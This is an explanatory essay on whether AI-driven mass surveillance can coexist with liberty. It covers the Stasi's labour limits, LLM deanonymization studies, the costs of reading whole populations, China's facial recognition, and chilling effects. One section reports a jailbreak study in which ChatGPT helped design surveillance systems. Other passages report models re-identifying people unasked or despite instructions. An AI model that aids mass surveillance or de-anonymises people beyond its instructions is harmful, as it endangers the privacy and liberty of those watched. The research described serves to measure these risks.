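# AI surveillance and liberty: can mass data collection for safety be made compatible with a free society?

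## What are mass surveillance, liberty and an aligned system?

Mass surveillance is the collection or analysis of data about a whole population, or a large part of it, without prior suspicion of the individuals. States justify it mainly on security grounds, because it may reveal terrorists, spies or hackers whose names the authorities do not yet know. Critics answer that it gives a government more power over its citizens than a free society can tolerate. For most of its history, the scale of mass surveillance was limited because people had to read the letters and listen to the calls. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that transcribe, read and summarise at very low cost are removing that limit. They have also raised the hope that a machine might do all the monitoring and show people only the few real dangers.

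### The five stages of surveillance

Surveillance is a series of steps, and a law or a machine can block one step without blocking the others. For example, cameras on a city's main roads photograph every passing car and its number plate (collection). A database keeps the records for a day, a year or indefinitely (retention). Software searches them for a pattern, such as every red car that used a certain road last month (search and analysis). An officer reads the results (access by a human). Then the police stop a driver, or an agency refuses somebody a permit (action against a person).

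The European Court of Human Rights made a similar division in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), a challenge to British interception of cross-border communications. It described four stages: interception together with initial storage, automated searching, examination by an analyst, and the later keeping, use and sharing of the product. Separating collection from retention makes five, which matters because a system could in principle read a message and keep nothing. The Court held that the right to private life applies at every stage, that storage alone is an interference, and that the intrusion grows as the process advances. It rejected the British government's argument that no meaningful intrusion took place until its services selected a message for examination. It did accept that interception followed by the immediate discarding of part of the material is not a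 particularly significant intrusion.

Different harms arise at different points, and collection alone can change behaviour. A driver who sees a camera cannot tell whether anyone keeps the picture, and may stay away from a lawful meeting. This is called a chilling effect, where people give up lawful speech, reading or association because they think someone may be watching.

Retaining data adds a danger that lasts as long as the records do. Thieves can steal them, a new government can inherit them, and officials can find new uses for them, which is known as function creep. The files of the Stasi, the East German Ministry for State Security, outlasted the state that compiled them. Gieseke's *The History of the Stasi* puts the surviving paper at 111 miles, even though the ministry destroyed or carried off perhaps a quarter of its files in its last winter. In March 1990, days before East Germany's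 first free election, those files ended the career of Wolfgang Schnur, a party leader and lawyer who had informed on his dissident clients. The public was surely better off knowing, but anonymous letters naming him had circulated since January, and Gieseke traces such leaks to former Stasi employees. Some wanted to divert attention from themselves, and others wanted revenge on informers who had broken with the ministry.

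Search and analysis produce errors, and a program that searches everyone's records can make them about anyone. It can also accurately reveal things a person never chose to disclose, and a human who reads the results could expose or blackmail that person. Bruce (2014), in *The Stasi at Home and Abroad*, found that Stasi officers typically prepared to recruit an informant by finding something compromising, such as a Nazi past or even an innocuous chat with a West German at a rest stop.

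The gravest harms of surveillance usually come from acting on the data. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) lists political imprisonment, refused university places, blocked promotions and dismissals among the consequences of Stasi spying, and notes that relatives often suffered too. A program can also freeze a bank account because of a pattern in the data without any human reading it, so a promise that no official will ever see the data gives the account holder little protection.

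Most safeguards work on one or two stages of surveillance. A retention limit requires collected data to be deleted after a set time, but it doesn't restrict what happens to the data before then. A warrant requirement may govern who can search a database without limiting what the database contains. Purpose limitation forbids using data collected for one purpose for another, but it depends on somebody noticing the second use. When an official calls a system safe, it is worth asking which stage the claim covers.

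### Whom the state watches and what it records

Targeted surveillance means monitoring a named person, device or account on the basis of specific suspicion. Police do this when they tap a suspected drug dealer's phone, whereas a state that stores every phone customer's call records is doing mass surveillance. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, did both. According to *Staatssicherheit. Ein Lesebuch zur DDR-Geheimpolizei*, a reader from the German Federal Archives, its telephone taps always targeted a particular person or number, while its postal inspectors could also pull letters from the mail regardless of address.

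Modern systems often combine mass and targeted surveillance in a single operation. The British warrants that the European Court of Human Rights examined named no individual. The agency chose the cables most likely to carry foreign communications of interest and apparently collected everything they carried. Its analysts could then search this material for one person's email address, but could open only what matched a search. An official could therefore truthfully say that analysts looked at a small selection, while a critic could truthfully say that the agency had collected the messages of a great many people of no interest to it. Much public argument about surveillance goes wrong by confusing collection with access.

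Surveillance can collect both content and metadata. Content is what a communication says, while metadata records who was in contact, when, where and for how long. In a call to a cancer clinic, the words are content, and the clinic's number, the hour and the length of the call are metadata. In *AI and Spying*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier describes two jobs for a private detective. A detective hired to bug your home will report your conversations, while one hired to follow you will report where you went, whom you met and what you bought. Schneier calls the first job "spying" and the second "surveillance", though in ordinary use surveillance covers both.

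Collecting the metadata of a single phone call may be less intrusive than listening to it, but this does not hold for metadata collected in bulk. The Court observed that metadata can reveal the identities and locations of the people communicating even when encryption hides the content, and that large collections of it allow an agency to map a person's social circle, movements and browsing. Agencies also found metadata practical because a computer could sort it without understanding what was said, whereas someone had to listen to the content.

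### The labour cost of watching East Germany

The Stasi remains the standard point of comparison for modern surveillance. In 2013, amid anger over American espionage against Europeans, European Commission president José Manuel Barroso reminded his audience that political police had spied on daily life in part of Germany only decades earlier (Spiekermann, 2014, *The Stasi and the HV A*). The number of people the Stasi needed is the most instructive thing about it for the question of AI.

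When the East German regime collapsed, the Stasi had 91,015 full-time employees and 173,000 informants. Together, by Bruce's calculation, they made up about one in every 50 East Germans aged 18 to 80. The Bundesarchiv reader gives a ratio of one full-time Stasi employee for every 180 inhabitants, compared with one KGB employee for almost 600 people in the Soviet Union. It describes the Stasi as probably the largest secret security apparatus in the world relative to population.

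The informant figure is less certain than it looks. Lichter and colleagues give 142,000 for the 1980s, while DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) reported the historian Helmut Müller-Enbergs's count of 189,000 for 1989. The counts probably differ partly because they include different groups of people. Well over a third of Bruce's 173,000 either lent their homes for secret meetings or were known loyalists who reported on the public mood in general terms. The full-time staff also included typists and night watchmen, and in the rural district of Perleberg only 24 of the 53 full-time employees did surveillance work.

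Even this apparatus could not follow what most people were saying. By the end of the 1980s the Stasi could tap at most 4,000 telephone conversations at once, and it had far too few people to evaluate them, according to the Bundesarchiv reader. Its Leipzig office had machines that could open and reseal up to 1,000 letters in a shift, but the ministry lacked the staff to run such equipment everywhere at full capacity and read the letters. In the district of Perleberg, officers held 2,787 meetings with informants in 1987, and the informants wrote more than 5,000 reports, roughly one for every nine adults of working age. From 1983 the ministry could hardly grow any further, because the state was running out of money.

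By a rough calculation, the Stasi had far too few staff to listen to everyone. It had one employee for every 180 inhabitants, or about 91,000 employees in a population of about 16.4 million. If microphones had recorded half an hour of talk a day from each inhabitant, they would have produced 8.2 million hours of recordings daily. Playing them all back in eight-hour shifts would have required about a million listeners, some eleven times the ministry's entire staff, not counting anyone needed for analysis.

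Schneier argues that this need for human labour has always limited mass spying, and that AI is about to remove that limit because software can summarise conversations, sort millions of them by topic and run in as many copies as the operator can pay for. A state that wanted to hear everything would then have to pay for computing instead of the impossibly large staff the Stasi would have needed.

### Privacy, liberty and alignment

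Social privacy is privacy from the people around you, such as family, neighbours and colleagues, while institutional privacy is privacy from states and companies. A person can gain one kind while losing some of the other. A teenager who searches online for information about contraception instead of asking a parent gains social privacy but gives up some institutional privacy to the search company. Modern life has offered many such trades, and people who accept them may still care about being watched. The Stasi's informers destroyed both kinds of privacy at once, because what a person told a friend could reach the state.

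Privacy and liberty are distinct, and how closely they are connected depends on what liberty means. Liberty as non-interference means nobody stops a person from acting as they choose, whether by force, punishment or threat. On this view, a database that no official ever uses against anyone leaves the people in it as free as before.

Liberty as non-domination is a stricter standard, under which a person is free only if nobody holds unchecked power to interfere with them, whether or not anyone exercises it. By this standard, the same idle database already makes people less free if its owner could use it against them at will and answer to nobody.

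An aligned system is an AI that reliably pursues the aims it was given and stays within the limits it was given. The term does not specify who sets those aims and limits, so a system may be aligned with its operator and still harm the people it watches.

An AI that faithfully served the Stasi's leaders would have left East Germans worse off, because it would have had none of the failings of the Stasi's human workforce. Officers earned promotions and bonuses partly by recruiting informants, so they filled their quotas with party members, whom the leadership had told them to leave alone and whom other citizens were unlikely to confide in. Informants recruited under pressure tended to report badly. One asked to be released because his Christianity forbade him to spy on people, and he carried on only after his officer asked whether he liked his teaching job. Laziness, quota-padding and conscience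 hindered the Stasi and must have spared some of the people it was after.

There are three broad answers to whether a free society can collect everyone's data for the sake of safety. One is that it never can, because the power this creates already injures liberty, however well the people in charge behave. Another is that it can under certain conditions, such as deletion rules, independent oversight or cryptography that hides innocent people's data. The European Court of Human Rights, for example, allows states to use bulk interception against serious external threats if they build in adequate safeguards against abuse. The third is that the AI itself could be the safeguard, if people had good reason to trust it to read everything, report only genuine threats and forget the rest.

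## What does advanced AI let a state learn about its citizens?

Most of the new abilities come from large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An LLM takes in text and produces text. An LLM connected to tools such as web search is called an agent, and it can run a search, read the results and choose what to look up next. A state could use LLMs and agents to do much of the desk work that Stasi officers once did, though the evidence for some of these abilities is much stronger than for others.

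### Reading and searching by meaning

At the most basic level, advanced AI can read large numbers of documents, messages or transcribed calls and summarize them or answer questions about them. According to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, analysts using older software first had to sort information into categories such as names and telephone numbers, whereas an LLM can work directly from reports, transcripts and posts.

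Schneier points out that a state that has kept its citizens' conversations can also search them later. If somebody commits an offence, software could go through their old conversations to see whether anyone told them to do it. To map a secret organisation, it could look for a person who gives similar instructions to several people, then find everyone those people passed the instructions on to.

Keyword search matches words rather than meanings, so a censor who blocks the word "strike" also blocks talk of baseball and misses a message that reads "nobody's going in on Monday". Search by meaning avoids this by turning each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software compares two lists by treating them as directions in space and measuring the angle between them. When an analyst types a description, the software turns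 it into an embedding too and returns the texts with the closest embeddings. The message about Monday would probably rank high in a search for people planning a strike, although it shares no word with the query. An analyst could also describe a type of person. Just Security gives the examples of asking who in a dataset holds "unAmerican" views, or who is likely to organise an anti-abortion rally.

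Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested how well search by meaning works on its own. They split the comment histories of 5,000 Reddit users in two, with a one-year gap between the halves. They mixed the later halves with those of 5,000 other people, then searched for the one most similar to each earlier half. For about 80% of users, the correct match ranked in the top 15 out of 10,000. The top result was much less reliable, because a search by meaning always returns the nearest text, even when nothing is a close match. The researchers therefore had an LLM read the 15 and choose among them. A state would probably work in the same way, using a cheap search to narrow the candidates and a more expensive model to read those that remain.

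### Inferring what people never said

People also give away facts that they never state, and LLMs can infer them. For *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues collected 520 Reddit profiles containing 5,814 comments and spent about 112 hours working out facts about the commenters, such as age, sex, location and income. They then gave the comments to nine LLMs. The best, GPT-4, agreed with the researchers on 85.5% of the facts, with agreement ranging from 97.8% for sex to 62.5% for income. In one example, GPT-4 placed a commenter in Melbourne from a complaint about waiting at a junction for a "hook turn", a manoeuvre drivers use there.

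The "correct" answers were the researchers' own conclusions, so the score measures agreement with careful human readers rather than with the truth. The researchers also chose forums where people were likely to reveal personal details. But the models cost about a hundredth as much as human readers, and deleting the obvious clues was only a partial defence. After a commercial tool removed the place names it could detect, GPT-4 still got the location right about 55% of the time, down from 86%.

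A government worried about its critics would most want to know people's political opinions. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLMs could tell Republicans from Democrats by what they wrote about other subjects. It studied 3,511 users of the debating site Debate.org who had declared a party, and about 2,000 Reddit users whose comments were well received on either a conservative or a Democratic forum. Given a single piece of writing, political or not, GPT-4o did only somewhat better than guessing, scoring 0.647 on Debate.org and 0.624 on Reddit, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Pooling each person's non-political writing and counting only the answers in which the model expressed most confidence raised the scores to 0.685 and 0.799. Writing about religion revealed more about party than writing about sport or music.

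A score of 0.8 means the model was wrong about roughly one person in five, and these were people who cared enough about politics to argue about it online. People with mixed views are presumably harder to classify. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models probably do better. A ruling party might accept that error rate when working out which towns to worry about, but such guesses are a very poor basis for dismissing a schoolteacher.

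### Putting names to anonymous text

Re-identification means working out who a person is from data that no longer contains names or other identifiers. Lermen and colleagues gave an agent descriptions of 338 people based on their posts on Hacker News, a technology forum. The researchers knew who these people were because all of them had linked their accounts to their profiles on LinkedIn, a professional network. They first removed names, links and handles. The agent then searched the web without help and named 226 people correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

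In a larger test, the researchers began with 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. They set the system to answer only when it was confident enough for 99% of its answers to be right. An older statistical method found 0.1% of the people, and search by meaning alone found 4.4%. When LLMs also read the 100 nearest candidates and checked the best one, the figure rose to 45.1%. Adding more accounts to the search made people surprisingly little harder to find. With the system set so that 90% of its answers were right, it found 68.3% of people among 1,000 accounts and 55.2% among 89,000.

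People who link a forum account to their CV aren't trying to hide, though, and the results from a set of real interviews are more modest. In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI, with some details redacted. Within weeks, Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, took the 24 interviews in which scientists mentioned a publication and traced 6 of them to specific published work, for less than 50 cents and in about four minutes each. Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to publication and that it regarded the redaction as a courtesy, not a safeguard.

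Scientists are easy to identify because a description of someone's research is almost unique to them. Across all 1,250 interviews, *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) counts 53 (about 4%) that an agent could tie to one person or a small group, while Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, verified 43 (about 3%). Both counts leave out correct guesses that nobody could confirm.

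To measure how often models named the right person, Wen and Li needed interviews with people whose identities were known, so they had an LLM write 822 artificial ones. Each drew on the public web pages of a real person who had once invited questions on a Reddit forum. The best five of the 15 model set-ups they tested correctly named 47 to 48% of the people. Interviews written from web pages are presumably easier to trace back to those pages than real ones would be, and the sample excluded anyone without a web presence. Even so, the models have improved quickly. On 143 interviews that at least one model had solved, GPT-4.1 Mini, released in April 2025, named 42% of the people, while GPT-5.6 Terra, released in July 2026, named 95%.

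The usual defences did badly on the same 143 interviews. After standard software masked the names, at least one model still identified the person in 85.3% of cases, because ordinary details such as a job, a project and a time span were enough. Instructing the models not to identify anyone cut their average accuracy from 75.1% to 21.6%, but in 37% of the cases where a model withheld the name, its searches had already found it. Blocking web access does not solve the problem either. Three models that anyone can download and run named 15 to 28% of the 822 people using only what they had learned in training.

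None of these researchers had access to tax records, identity-card photographs or phone locations. A state already has much of this data and can buy more from commercial data brokers, so the published results may well underestimate what a state could learn.

### Joining records and following movements

Intelligence agencies were combining datasets long before LLMs. Just Security describes software that links records sharing a name or phone number and builds what analysts call a "pattern of life", meaning a person's routines, contacts and regular journeys. AI agents can now link records that share no such identifier.

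In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) repeated a well-known attack on film ratings that Netflix had released without names. They gave an AI agent 1,000 anonymous rating histories and a few ratings by one of those people, with the dates and scores of those few ratings deliberately blurred. With two ratings, GPT-5 picked the right history 79.2% of the time, compared with 56 to 60% for the original method, which specialists had built by hand. With eight ratings, GPT-5 was right 99% of the time. Claude 4.5 did no better than the original method with two ratings.

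The same team gave an agent 40 search histories that the internet company AOL had released in 2006. They chose histories with repeated searches about the same places, jobs or interests, and excluded any in which people searched for their own names. The agent found 10 names that the researchers could confirm from public evidence. Identifying the person behind a history links them to every search in it, including any about an illness, a debt or a family crisis.

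An agency might get names without asking for them. In a third experiment, Ko and colleagues gave AI agents an ordinary analysis task on paired datasets and did not mention identifying anyone. Claude 4.5 still linked the right person in 16 of 20 cases, which a rule against requesting an identity would not have prevented.

Phone movements can reveal a lot about people, even without analysing anything they say or write. Schneier suggests looking for two phones that moved towards each other, switched off, and came back on an hour later moving apart, which could mean their owners had met secretly.

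Cameras can record people who leave their phones at home. Face-recognition software measures the layout of a face and compares it with stored faces, and plate readers do something similar for cars. If many cameras feed one database, a state can combine separate sightings to learn a person's route, when they travelled, where they regularly stop and who they are with. According to reports reviewed by Hussain (2026) in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, China's Sharp Eyes programme combines cameras, plate readers and mapping tools in this way. These reports establish that states have built such systems, but they don't measure how often the systems follow the right person. Some of the evidence on accuracy is discouraging. Hussain cites high rates of false matches in live use in Britain, and an American case in which police arrested a Black man after face-recognition software confused him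 with someone else.

### Asking ChatGPT to design the system

Hussain's own experiment tested whether a public chatbot would help to build such systems. In May 2026, Hussain sent 110 requests to the free version of ChatGPT, each in a fresh session. Half were plain requests, and half used jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's safeguards, such as presenting the request as fiction. ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of the 55 plain requests and 40 of the 55 jailbreaks, or 73 of the 110 in total. When the failed plain requests were repeated with a stock jailbreak phrase in front, it helped with another eight. ChatGPT was most helpful with requests that combined several kinds of surveillance, such as designing a social credit system. It helped with 80% of requests about physical infrastructure, the second-highest rate, and 44% of those about disinformation and censorship,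 the lowest. Asked to plan a camera network with maximum coverage, for instance, it suggested spacing and overlaps that would allow continuous tracking from one zone to the next.

The overall figure of 66% does not measure ChatGPT's general rate of compliance. Hussain adjusted the style of the requests after seeing what worked in a pilot, and some of them could have come from an engineer doing ordinary work. OpenAI does not disclose which version of the model its public site used, so nobody can repeat the test exactly.

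This kind of help probably matters most to a small police force or a private company. A large intelligence service already employs people who can plan a camera network, and it can run downloadable models on its own machines, where no outside company can refuse its requests. Even so, OpenAI reported in February 2025 that it had banned accounts, which it attributed to China, for using ChatGPT to debug a tool that searched social media for human rights demonstrations.

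### The cost of reading everyone

If a state had a text record of everything its people said and wrote, the cost of having a model read it all would be easy to estimate. Using East Germany's population of 16.4 million allows a comparison with the Stasi.

The health study *Smartphone-Detected Ambient Speech and Self-Reported Measures of Anxiety and Depression* used 15-second recordings from the phones of 86 people and detected an average of 4,379 words per person in about 3,647 clips. At that rate, a phone would pick up roughly 6,900 words in 24 hours, which overstates what its owner says because it includes other people talking nearby. Adding a guess of 3,100 words for messages, emails and posts gives a total of 10,000 words per person per day.

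AI companies charge by the token, which is a word or part of one. The investment firm Bond cites OpenAI's rule of thumb that 100 tokens make about 75 words, so 10,000 words come to about 13,333 tokens. The blog post *AI Is Getting Cheaper — Fast. Here's the Data* (2026) put the price of GPT-5 in April 2026 at one dollar for 800,000 tokens. The human readers are assumed to read 250 words a minute and earn $15 an hour.

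| | Language model | Human readers |
|---|---|---|
| Work to read one person's day | 13,333 tokens | 40 minutes |
| Price | $1 per 800,000 tokens | $15 an hour |
| Cost of one person's day | 1.7 cents | $10 |
| Cost of 16.4 million people for a year | about $100 million | about $60 billion |

The model is 600 times cheaper than human readers, and most governments could afford its $100 million a year. Using human readers would also require nearly 1.4 million people reading for eight hours every day, a staff as unattainable as the million listeners the Stasi would have needed.

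The sum excludes microphones, transcription, storage and the model's written summaries. Companies charge several times more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads, but the summaries would still add little because 100 words per person come to only 133 tokens. More importantly, the sum only covers reading each person's day once and in isolation. Comparing what different people said, or searching last year's records to answer a new question, would cost extra. Using agents to investigate people would also add to the cost. At the $1 to $4 per profile that Lermen and colleagues paid, investigating every inhabitant once would cost between $16 million and $66 million.

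These prices are falling fast. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026), a report from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has dropped by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye 2026) gives the example of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science exam. In January 2025 this cost about 30 cents a question, and less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents. If the 13-fold rate held, the bill of $100 million would fall to $7.7 million after one year and about $600,000 after two.

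It may not hold, because Epoch measured performance in mathematics, science and games, and the price of interpreting family gossip could change at a different rate. The decline for any given level of performance also seems to slow over time. *Yapay zekada benzeri görülmemiş ucuzlama rallisi*, an account of the report in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ, puts the decline at 66% a quarter at first and 32% after two years. At 32% a quarter, next year's bill would be $21 million. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an even slower estimate for one mathematics competition, 3.23-fold a year, which would leave $31 million. These differences hardly matter for a national government, which could already afford the full price, but they matter more for how soon a city police department or a medium-sized company could do the same.

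### Where the analysis fails

The cost estimate applies only if the state already has everyone's messages and conversations, which it usually won't. End-to-end encryption hides the content of a message from everyone except the sender and the recipient. Voice assistants in people's homes listen all the time, but as Schneier notes, nobody is saving those conversations yet.

Gaps in the data weaken the other abilities too. When Lermen and colleagues matched Reddit users by the films they discussed, with the system set to be right 90% of the time, they found 48.1% of the people who had mentioned ten or more of the same films in both places, but only 3.1% of those with one film in common. In Wen and Li's tests, a model named the right person 91.2% of the time once that person had appeared in its search results, but even with the best set-up, the right person appeared for only 53.3% of the interviews.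 Somebody who writes little and stays off the web is still hard to find, and that probably describes a careful terrorist better than it describes most citizens.

When a model fails to identify someone, it may name the wrong person. Wen and Li looked at cases in which the right person appeared in the search results but the model gave a different answer. In 81.6% of these cases, it named another specific person. A stranger could therefore come under suspicion because of an interview someone else gave.

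Asking models how confident they are helps show which names are likely to be correct. For the six strongest set-ups, keeping only answers labelled high or very high confidence raised the share of correct names from 18–45% to 89–97%. But the labels are not equally reliable across models. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right in 97% of its "very high" answers but only 44% of its "high" ones. DeepSeek-V4 Flash was right in 99% of its "very high" answers with web search and 55% without it, so an analyst who had learned to trust that label with search would be badly misled without it.

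Analysts may trust the output anyway. Just Security warns of automation bias, the tendency to assume a computer's answer is correct unless something proves otherwise, and says an agency's incentives can make it worse. An official who ignores a warning that turns out to be true may lose their job, while one who acts on a false warning may never hear of it again. The person wrongly flagged could end up on a watchlist that is almost impossible to challenge. LLMs probably strengthen automation bias, because they can explain a wrong answer as fluently as a right one.

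Predictions about what people will do are the hardest output to check. In the experiments above, the researchers could score an answer because they knew, or could find out, who had written the text. No one can check a prediction about who will carry out an attack next year in the same way. Attacks are rare, so there are few past cases to learn from, and if the police detain a suspect, no one finds out what that person would have done. If they only watch and nothing happens, the model may have been wrong, or the suspect may have changed their mind. An agency could therefore run a predictive system for years without learning whether it works. States have acted on such predictions anyway. Hussain cites reports that China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which checks people for supposed signs of instability, has sometimes triggered interventions based on uncertain probabilities.

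## What happens to a society when the state watches it?

The effects of surveillance are hard to measure because states watch most closely where they already expect trouble. If people in a heavily watched town protest little and distrust each other, surveillance may have caused that, or the secret police may have gone there because of it. The most convincing studies use chance factors, such as the weather or an old administrative border, to tell cause from effect.

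### Facial recognition and protest in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) tests whether facial recognition helps an authoritarian government prevent protest, using two sets of records from China. The first, drawn from a database of news reports, covers 9,267 episodes of local unrest between 2014 and 2020, including protests, public demands and threats such as calls for a boycott. The second, drawn from almost three million government contracts, contains 28,023 that police and other security bodies signed with facial-recognition companies. In one of these, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that would cover at least 30 million people.

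Police bought more AI surveillance technology after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (the tier of government below a province) rose by one standard deviation, a measure of typical variation, their purchases rose by about a fifth of a standard deviation in the next quarter. They also bought more high-resolution cameras.

It is harder to tell whether the purchases reduced protest, because police were buying in the places most likely to see more of it. The researchers used the weather to address this problem. On days when there is unrest somewhere in China, thunder, rain and other local weather affect whether people elsewhere protest too. The researchers used 18 weather measurements to predict how much unrest each prefecture would have in each quarter. They then checked whether weather that favoured unrest led to less of it where police already had more facial recognition.

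A one-standard-deviation increase in past purchases cut the effect of the weather by about a quarter, and buying cameras and facial recognition together cut it by about half. Cameras alone made no difference, presumably because someone still had to identify the people in the pictures. Facial recognition bought by hospitals, banks and schools had no clear effect either, which counts against the explanation that well-run prefectures both buy more technology and have less unrest.

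The weather was random, but prefectures chose how much facial recognition to buy, and those that spent heavily may also have pressured employers or arrested organisers. Controlling for past police hiring barely changed the result, but the researchers could not observe everything a worried local official might do. The result also falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance in two of the four versions of the main test. Facial recognition plausibly suppressed some protest, but the figure of a quarter is much less certain. Beraja and colleagues say they are not claiming that China's stability rests mainly on AI.

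They also found that police departments hired fewer officers in the year after buying facial recognition, and that more of the new recruits worked at desks. Within two years of a first police contract in an area with recent unrest, the companies selling the technology were producing about 49% more software, and they became three times as likely to start exporting. Repression in one country can therefore help pay for tools that other governments buy.

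### Language models and the monitoring of Uyghurs

Those records end before Chinese police could have bought a modern language model. Outsiders know about the newer systems mostly from leaks and from AI companies that catch their own users. These sources are better evidence of what officials want than of whether the systems work.

In March 2025 the news site TechCrunch described a leaked Chinese dataset of about 133,000 texts, meant to help a language model flag politically sensitive writing. The texts included complaints about rural poverty and police officers who extorted money from business owners. A keyword search would miss many of these complaints. It is unclear who built the dataset.

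OpenAI reported in October 2025 that a user with apparent links to the Chinese government had asked ChatGPT to help draft a proposal for a tool to track Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people from Xinjiang, in western China. The tool would have compared travel bookings with police records to warn of their movements. The request does not prove that anyone built it. But the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, reported in *The Party's AI* (2025) that state-backed researchers in China were developing language models for Uyghur and other minority languages, partly to monitor public opinion. Presumably few Chinese censors can read those languages, so the models could help the state monitor conversations it used to find hard to follow.

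Xinjiang's predictive policing system, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, combines data from cameras, Wi-Fi and police checkpoints, according to *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism* by Barez, Friend and colleagues. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the platform's police app in 2019 and found that "suspicious" behaviour included using too much electricity and avoiding the front door.

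In 2020 the same organisation published its analysis of a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture whom the platform had flagged. One woman was on the list for "links to sensitive countries" because she had received four calls from a foreign number. Researchers rang the number and found that it belonged to her sister. The software may have recorded the calls accurately, but the injustice was in the policy of treating a call from a sister abroad as grounds for detention. Better software would only have helped the authorities enforce that policy more thoroughly.

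### What the Stasi's informers left behind

East Germany's surveillance ended with the regime, so researchers can study its lasting effects. Lichter and colleagues compared places with different numbers of Stasi informers. In the 1980s the average county had about 38 active informers for every 10,000 inhabitants, but the figure ranged from 12 to 103.

A simple comparison of all East German counties gives the wrong answer about how surveillance affected trust. People from counties with more informers were slightly more trusting of strangers, perhaps because the Stasi recruited most heavily in places that were already sociable and prosperous. The researchers therefore compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a district border. Districts could not make laws, so people on both sides lived under the same national rules. But each district's Stasi office decided how to watch its territory,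 and some recruited far more informers than others.

Two neighbouring counties could still differ for local reasons, so the researchers predicted each county's informer density from the average in the rest of its district. This isolates the part of the difference that came from the district office's habits. The researchers also checked the 1920s and 1930s, before the Stasi existed, and found no matching differences in turnout, unemployment or religion between the paired counties.

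They then used a long-running household survey, classifying people by where they lived in 1989 even if they later moved. The results below are for an increase of one standard deviation in informer density, or about 14 more informers per 10,000 inhabitants.

| Outcome after reunification | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Trust in strangers | 0.1 standard deviations lower |
| Intention to vote | 4.5 percentage points lower |
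| Monthly income | €84 lower |
| Time spent unemployed | 1.4 percentage points higher |
| Chance of becoming self-employed | 1.6 percentage points lower |

The loss of political interest was visible right after reunification, while the effects on income and unemployment appeared only in the mid-1990s. This order fits the researchers' explanation that distrust came first and held people back once they had to find jobs and business partners in a market economy. Less education also seems to account for much of the lost income. The effects faded somewhat in the 2000s and were smaller for people born in 1974 or later, who had spent only part of their childhood under the regime.

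Turnout was already lower in the heavily watched counties at the 1990 elections, two years before citizens could ask to read their files, so the harm did not depend on finding out afterwards who had informed on them. Fear of arrest alone cannot explain the results either, because the estimates hardly changed when the researchers allowed for the number of political arrests. But the Stasi also punished people in ways that left no arrest record, such as blocking a promotion.

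The study's main weakness is that its results depend heavily on the method. The estimated effect on trust changes sign between the simple comparison and the comparison of neighbouring counties, so the conclusion relies on the assumption that paired counties were alike in everything but their informers. Checks against older data make this assumption reasonable, though not certain. The evidence for an effect on self-employment is weaker than for the others because it narrowly fails some of the stricter statistical tests.

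### What people stopped reading after the Snowden disclosures

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), gave journalists documents showing how extensively the agency collected phone and internet data. Millions of people learned this at about the same time, so researchers could check whether what people read changed afterward.

Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, counted visits to 48 English Wikipedia articles between January 2012 and August 2014. The articles matched terms that the US Department of Homeland Security listed under terrorism for its social media monitoring, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". Average monthly visits fell 19.5% in the months after the June 2013 surveillance disclosures. Visits had been rising until then, and relative to that trend the immediate drop was just over 30%.

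That figure needs several corrections. Readership of the Hamas article surged during the Gaza conflicts of November 2012 and July 2014, and excluding that article reduces the drop to just under 25%. Visits to English Wikipedia as a whole also fell by about 15% at the same time. If terrorism articles would have shared that decline anyway, about ten percentage points remain. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 probably raised interest in terrorism just before the leak, which would make the later fall look bigger.

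Comparison with other subjects is evidence of some chilling effect. Visits to the 30 terrorism articles that raised the most privacy concerns fell by about 26%, while visits to 25 articles about domestic security, such as the one on the Department of Homeland Security, did not change significantly.

It is much less clear how long the effect lasted. With the Hamas article included, visits dropped and then resumed their gradual rise. Without it, a monthly gain of about 41,000 visits turned into a monthly loss of about 26,000. Penney describes this decline as possibly permanent, but the data stop 14 months after the leak, and the conclusion is fragile because it depends on whether one article out of 48 is included.

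Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker tracked Google searches for 282 terms in eleven countries, after asking people how likely each term was to get them into trouble, according to the summary of their paper posted on The Living Library. In the United States, searches for terms that might attract the US government's attention fell by about 5%, according to the Brennan Center's *What Americans Actually Do When Government Watching*. Searches for popular terms and for embarrassing ones such as "herpes" did not show the same change, which suggests that people were reacting to the government in particular.

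Accounts differ on the size of the fall, however. VentureBeat's *NSA spying is causing Americans to self censor their internet activity* puts it at only 2.2%. *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), a post on the statistics blog StatsChat, describes the change as small but definite and says it is a wild exaggeration to claim that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words.

Later studies have mostly asked people about their own behaviour. In a Pew survey cited by the Brennan Center, 30% of American adults said they had taken at least one step to hide information from the government, such as changing their privacy settings. Penney's *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online* (2017) asked people how they would react to four hypothetical situations, but such answers are weaker evidence than a change in what people actually read.

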